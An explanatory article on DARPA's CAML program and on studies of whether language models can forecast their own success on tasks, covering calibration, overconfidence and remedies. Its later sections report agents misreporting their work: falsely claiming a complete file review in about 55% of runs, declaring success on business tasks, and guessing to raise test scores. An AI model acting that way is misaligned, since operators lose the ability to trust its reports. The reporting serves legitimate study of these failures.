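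By 2022, BAE also wanted to extend its method to controlling drone swarms. If five drones search for someone and each has a 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8% if their failures are independent, but only 70% if fog makes them all fail together. The software would therefore need to account for the conditions the drones share, as well as forecast each drone's success. Planer and Sierchio describe the extension as continuing research and report no results from it.

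The lack of published demonstrations is only weak evidence that none took place. BAE's paper carries a notice approving it for public release, and a company that needs such approval may run tests it never describes publicly. But without a published result, nobody outside the program can judge whether competence reports helped on a military mission.

### A symposium and a notice

In November 2022, around when the research phase was due to end, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosted a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, called Lessons Learned for Autonomous Assessment of Machine Abilities. The organizers came from Draper, Raytheon, Colorado and three other universities. *Proceedings of AAAI FSS-22 Symposium* lists eight papers, including ones on BAE's scores and SRI's interestingness analysis. Acharya, Ahmed and colleagues count ten in their account of the meeting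 and describe the subject as "very new", although DARPA had by then been funding it for three years.

Groups of participants each discussed one of four autonomous systems. They asked whether such systems need competence awareness, and how engineers should divide their time between perfecting a system and analyzing its current competence. The answer probably depends on the weakness. If BAE's engineers know that their network does badly in snow, training it on more data from snow is likely to help more than a warning. A warning is more useful for weaknesses they can't fix before the mission, and a way of finding unknown conditions is useful for weaknesses they haven't noticed.

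Jiangying Zhou, who had launched CAML at DARPA, joined the closing panel as an employee of Raytheon BBN, a CAML contractor. Such moves are common because DARPA appoints its program managers for limited terms. On 31 March 2023, a DARPA project summary on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office listed Lael Rudd as the project's lead. It restated the program's aims but included no results.

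DARPA later marked the program complete on its official page. The undated notice includes no scores, final report or list of demonstrations. The program description above it still uses the future tense, with CAML expected to "facilitate mission planning".

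## Can language models say what they are able to do?

A competence statement for BAE's obstacle detector came at the end of a long calculation. A large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, can write one without any such calculation. People often estimate their chances in that text, so the model can easily produce "I'm 90% sure I can fix this." The sentence may reflect something in the model that tracks success, or it may only be what a person would plausibly write at that point. To find out, researchers have to compare many such statements with what the model then does.

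The question now matters in practice because companies use language models as agents that edit software, run commands and search the web over dozens of steps. Someone who assigns such an agent a repair needs to know whether it can do the job, as the dispatcher with the doughnut truck did. Most research on the question came after CAML's research phase, and the program doesn't appear to have funded any of it.

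### Four signals of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the softmax function to give every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of one wording, and the same fact can be worded in several ways. If a model answers "Canberra" 50% of the time and "It's Canberra" 45% of the time, each answer looks doubtful on its own, even though the model names Canberra 95% of the time.

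Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. This works even when a company keeps the token probabilities private, but the percentage is itself generated text.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Such disagreement is a useful warning that the answers are unreliable. But when they asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten attempts gave either 2 or 3, so at least five agreed on the same wrong answer.

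The fourth signal comes from a probe, a small model trained on labeled examples to predict success from the language model's internal activations. SAFE, the failure detector for robots, works this way. A probe needs access to the activations, and it may not work on tasks unlike those in its examples.

A language model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, compared the two in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it worked through simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. In all three settings, the spread of the token probabilities predicted success better than the stated percentages, which were close to useless.

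### Questions with short answers

The best-known early evidence of self-knowledge in language models comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked models to propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, called P(True). Larger models did this well, and did better after seeing several of their own attempts. The researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one, which is closer to a forecast of competence. The models predicted P(IK) well, but their estimates were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

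Newer models do well on questions of this kind. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of Claude and GPT-5 models with that of one human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Stating "76%" every time would have scored 0.182, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105, against 0.208 for a constant forecast, a slightly larger improvement. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, scored 0.251, a little worse than a constant forecast. The comparison includes only one person and excludes questions that a model refused, which for GPT-5 Nano was 112 of 600.

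Models' behavior also gives some evidence. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or look for outside information first. They looked for information 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), Prato, Huang and colleagues asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and found that sufficiently large models stopped at about the right point. But in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), Ezra, Weizman and Azaria found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own output, such as whether they would refuse a question, and that larger models were not consistently better.

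### Forecasts for whole tasks

DARPA wanted a forecast for a task, and three studies from 2026 compare such forecasts with results.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. For each task, a second copy of the model attempting it, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the attempt and again after seeing the finished repair.

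In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked language models for a forecast based only on the task description. The tasks were command-line jobs, split into an easier set of 100 and a harder set of 89.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. It then worked on them for about three weeks. After an audit, 87 problems counted. (DARPA did fund this study, through a mathematics program called expMath.)

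Some of the forecasts below come from adding the reported gap to the actual success rate.

| Model | Tasks | Forecast before | Forecast after | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 64% | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line, easier | 86% | not asked | 73% |
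| GLM-5.2 | Command line, harder | 77% | not asked | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Command line, easier | 77% | not asked | 55% |
| Tmax-9B | Command line, harder | 56% | not asked | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, easier | 80% | not asked | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command line, harder | 63% | not asked | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical problems | 62% | not asked | 10% |

Every forecast is too high, but on the harder command-line tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts by nearly as much as their success rates fell. An engineer who took the gap between a model's forecast and its success rate on the easier set, and subtracted it from the model's forecast on the harder set, would have come within three points of the actual success rate. The correction is different for each model, and it fixes only the average forecast.

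An operator also needs to know which tasks will fail, and the forecasts are weak at this. For the software repairs, forecasts made before the attempt had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts made after seeing the finished repair were no better, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. With 100 tasks, the differences are not statistically significant. Always forecasting the model's average success rate would have given a better Brier score than any of the forecasts.

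The mathematical forecasts ranked the problems better, with an AUROC of 0.714. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are bad as probabilities but useful for choosing where to use computing time. That is plausible, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and some of the solved problems shared a method, which weakens the evidence further.

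### During the task, and after it

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it learns more about its task. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of software problems, and gave a new forecast after every action. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve but also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

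Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend. They had a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read each run so far and forecast its chance of success. The average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. Forecasts fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a drop was little evidence that a run would fail. The two studies differ in who made the forecast, and an agent judging its own progress may see a plan coming together where an observer sees unfinished work.

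Models' reports after a task can also be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), from Tara Research, tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, its final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

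Language models show a similar weakness in data analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent estimated how often a repeat of an analysis would give a more positive result. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequencies when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when there was no effect, which is when a warning matters most.

### Does experience help?

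To test whether models become more cautious after repeated failure, Barkan's group offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining was free. The model saw the result of every contract it had accepted, and the researchers told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They chose the tasks so that half were within its ability.

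After eight contracts, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%, but some made better decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 changed little and roughly broke even. The ranking of tasks by confidence improved only slightly, so Sonnet's gain came mostly from being more selective. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing on average, so Sonnet's forecasts must have contained useful information from the start, and it learned from experience to require a higher forecast before accepting.

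The models' decisions were also roughly consistent with their own stated probabilities. This suggests that the probabilities informed the decisions, and that poor decisions came from estimates that were too high.

A written record can help a model assess its own work more than a general impression can. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to estimate how long their work would take and, afterward, how long it had taken. The agents' forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people usually underestimate. Their later estimates depended heavily on time cues in the record of the run. Without those cues, the typical error grew about fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1.

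### Knowing the task or knowing oneself

A model can make informative forecasts of its own success without any self-knowledge. If it recognizes hard problems, it will be less confident about them, and it will usually be right, because most models fail on hard problems. Barkan's contracts can't separate this ability from self-knowledge, because they included only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed.

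Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether language models know their own abilities. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six collections covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Then they compared pairs of models on the questions where one said yes and the other said no. If models know their own abilities, the one that said yes should do better on those questions. It hardly did, and the small advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for one model being better overall. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

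The rider in DARPA's example compared two vehicles that each reported their own competence. Those reports were useful because each was based on that vehicle's own record of attempts. Two language models may instead both be reporting how hard the task looks. In one of Suvarna's command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

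Moran and Whiting's conclusion is limited by their use of yes-or-no answers, which hide differences of degree, and mostly short questions. They also mention work by Binder and colleagues in which models, after extra training, predicted their own behavior better than outside observers did. Mathematics looked like an exception at first, but the models that did well there were solving the problem before they answered, which Moran and Whiting don't count as self-knowledge. An operator might not care about the distinction, since the doughnut truck also estimates its chances by simulating the trip. But for a long task, solving it first takes as much work as doing it.

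Language models show the strongest signs of self-knowledge when the questions are short, the model has already proposed an answer, and the study measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Studies mostly find overconfidence when the task has many steps and they measure whether the stated percentage matches the success rate. Comparing a model's forecast with another model's results is a stricter test than either of these measures, but few studies include it.

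### Why guessing pays

Part of the explanation is how developers train and test language models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, but some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

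Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests give that answer no credit. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it always guesses, it scores about 68 and ranks higher, but gives about 32 wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used tests that score this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench.

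Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, since adding a few tests for false statements wouldn't outweigh all the others. If a wrong answer lost one point in the example, the guesser would score 36 and the honest model 60. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k).

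*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and, according to *On the Fundamental Limits*, often prefer confident ones. The second is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. This doesn't conflict with Kalai's argument, because a model that can decline to answer can avoid false statements without matching the truth on every question.

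The argument about scoring explains why a model guesses when it could decline, but it explains less well why a model that has to give a percentage gives one that is too high. In Barkan's contracts, the forecasts were too high even though declining was free and failure was expensive. One possible cause is training that never checks a stated percentage against the outcome. Testing this would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

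*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success. The software returned errors for badly formed requests but not for poor business decisions. The paper suggests that because coding agents get constant feedback in training on whether their code runs, they may learn to treat code that runs as a finished job.

### Attempts at a remedy

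The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to change the question. When Kaddour's group told the reviewing copy of each model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the average forecast of success fell from 61% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 73% to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex. These forecasts were still far above the true success rates of 27% and 35%, and each review cost more than twice as much. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell equally for good and bad repairs, so the new question lowered them without helping the model distinguish the two. Rescaling the original forecasts to fit actual results reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which is promising but not statistically significant.

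Hathidara changed the training instead. The agent gave a confidence c at every step, and at the end of the task it earned a reward for each step:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so honesty pays. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43.

After the model was trained on recorded runs, the AUROC of its step-by-step confidence rose from near chance to 0.68 for household chores, 0.72 for text games and 0.85 for shopping. Hathidara then tested a much simpler predictor that used only the position of the step and the length of the output. It scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on chores and text games. Late steps mostly belong to runs that are going badly, and any signal that changes with time reflects this. With the effects of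 position and length removed, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so those effects don't explain all of the gain.

In a live version of the household chores, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Like Moran and Whiting's models, it mostly learned how hard each task was, though here the difficulty was measured by the agent's own results.

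Agents also have to act on what they detect. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training with a reward for asking good questions improved a mid-sized model, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered ordinary tasks so that nobody could complete them, for instance by asking for eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent using GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but stopped and gave the right reason in only 26. They then used a program to search for better instructions and control software for the agent, without retraining the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share of correct responses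 rose from 45% to 94%.

In simulated customer service, an agent improved in the same way responded correctly to 8 of 32 new impossible tasks, no more than before. Its success rate on 32 matching possible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. A search that rewarded both finishing possible tasks and stopping at impossible ones kept the success rate at 59%, and the resulting agent responded correctly to 10 of the impossible tasks, an improvement that could be due to chance.
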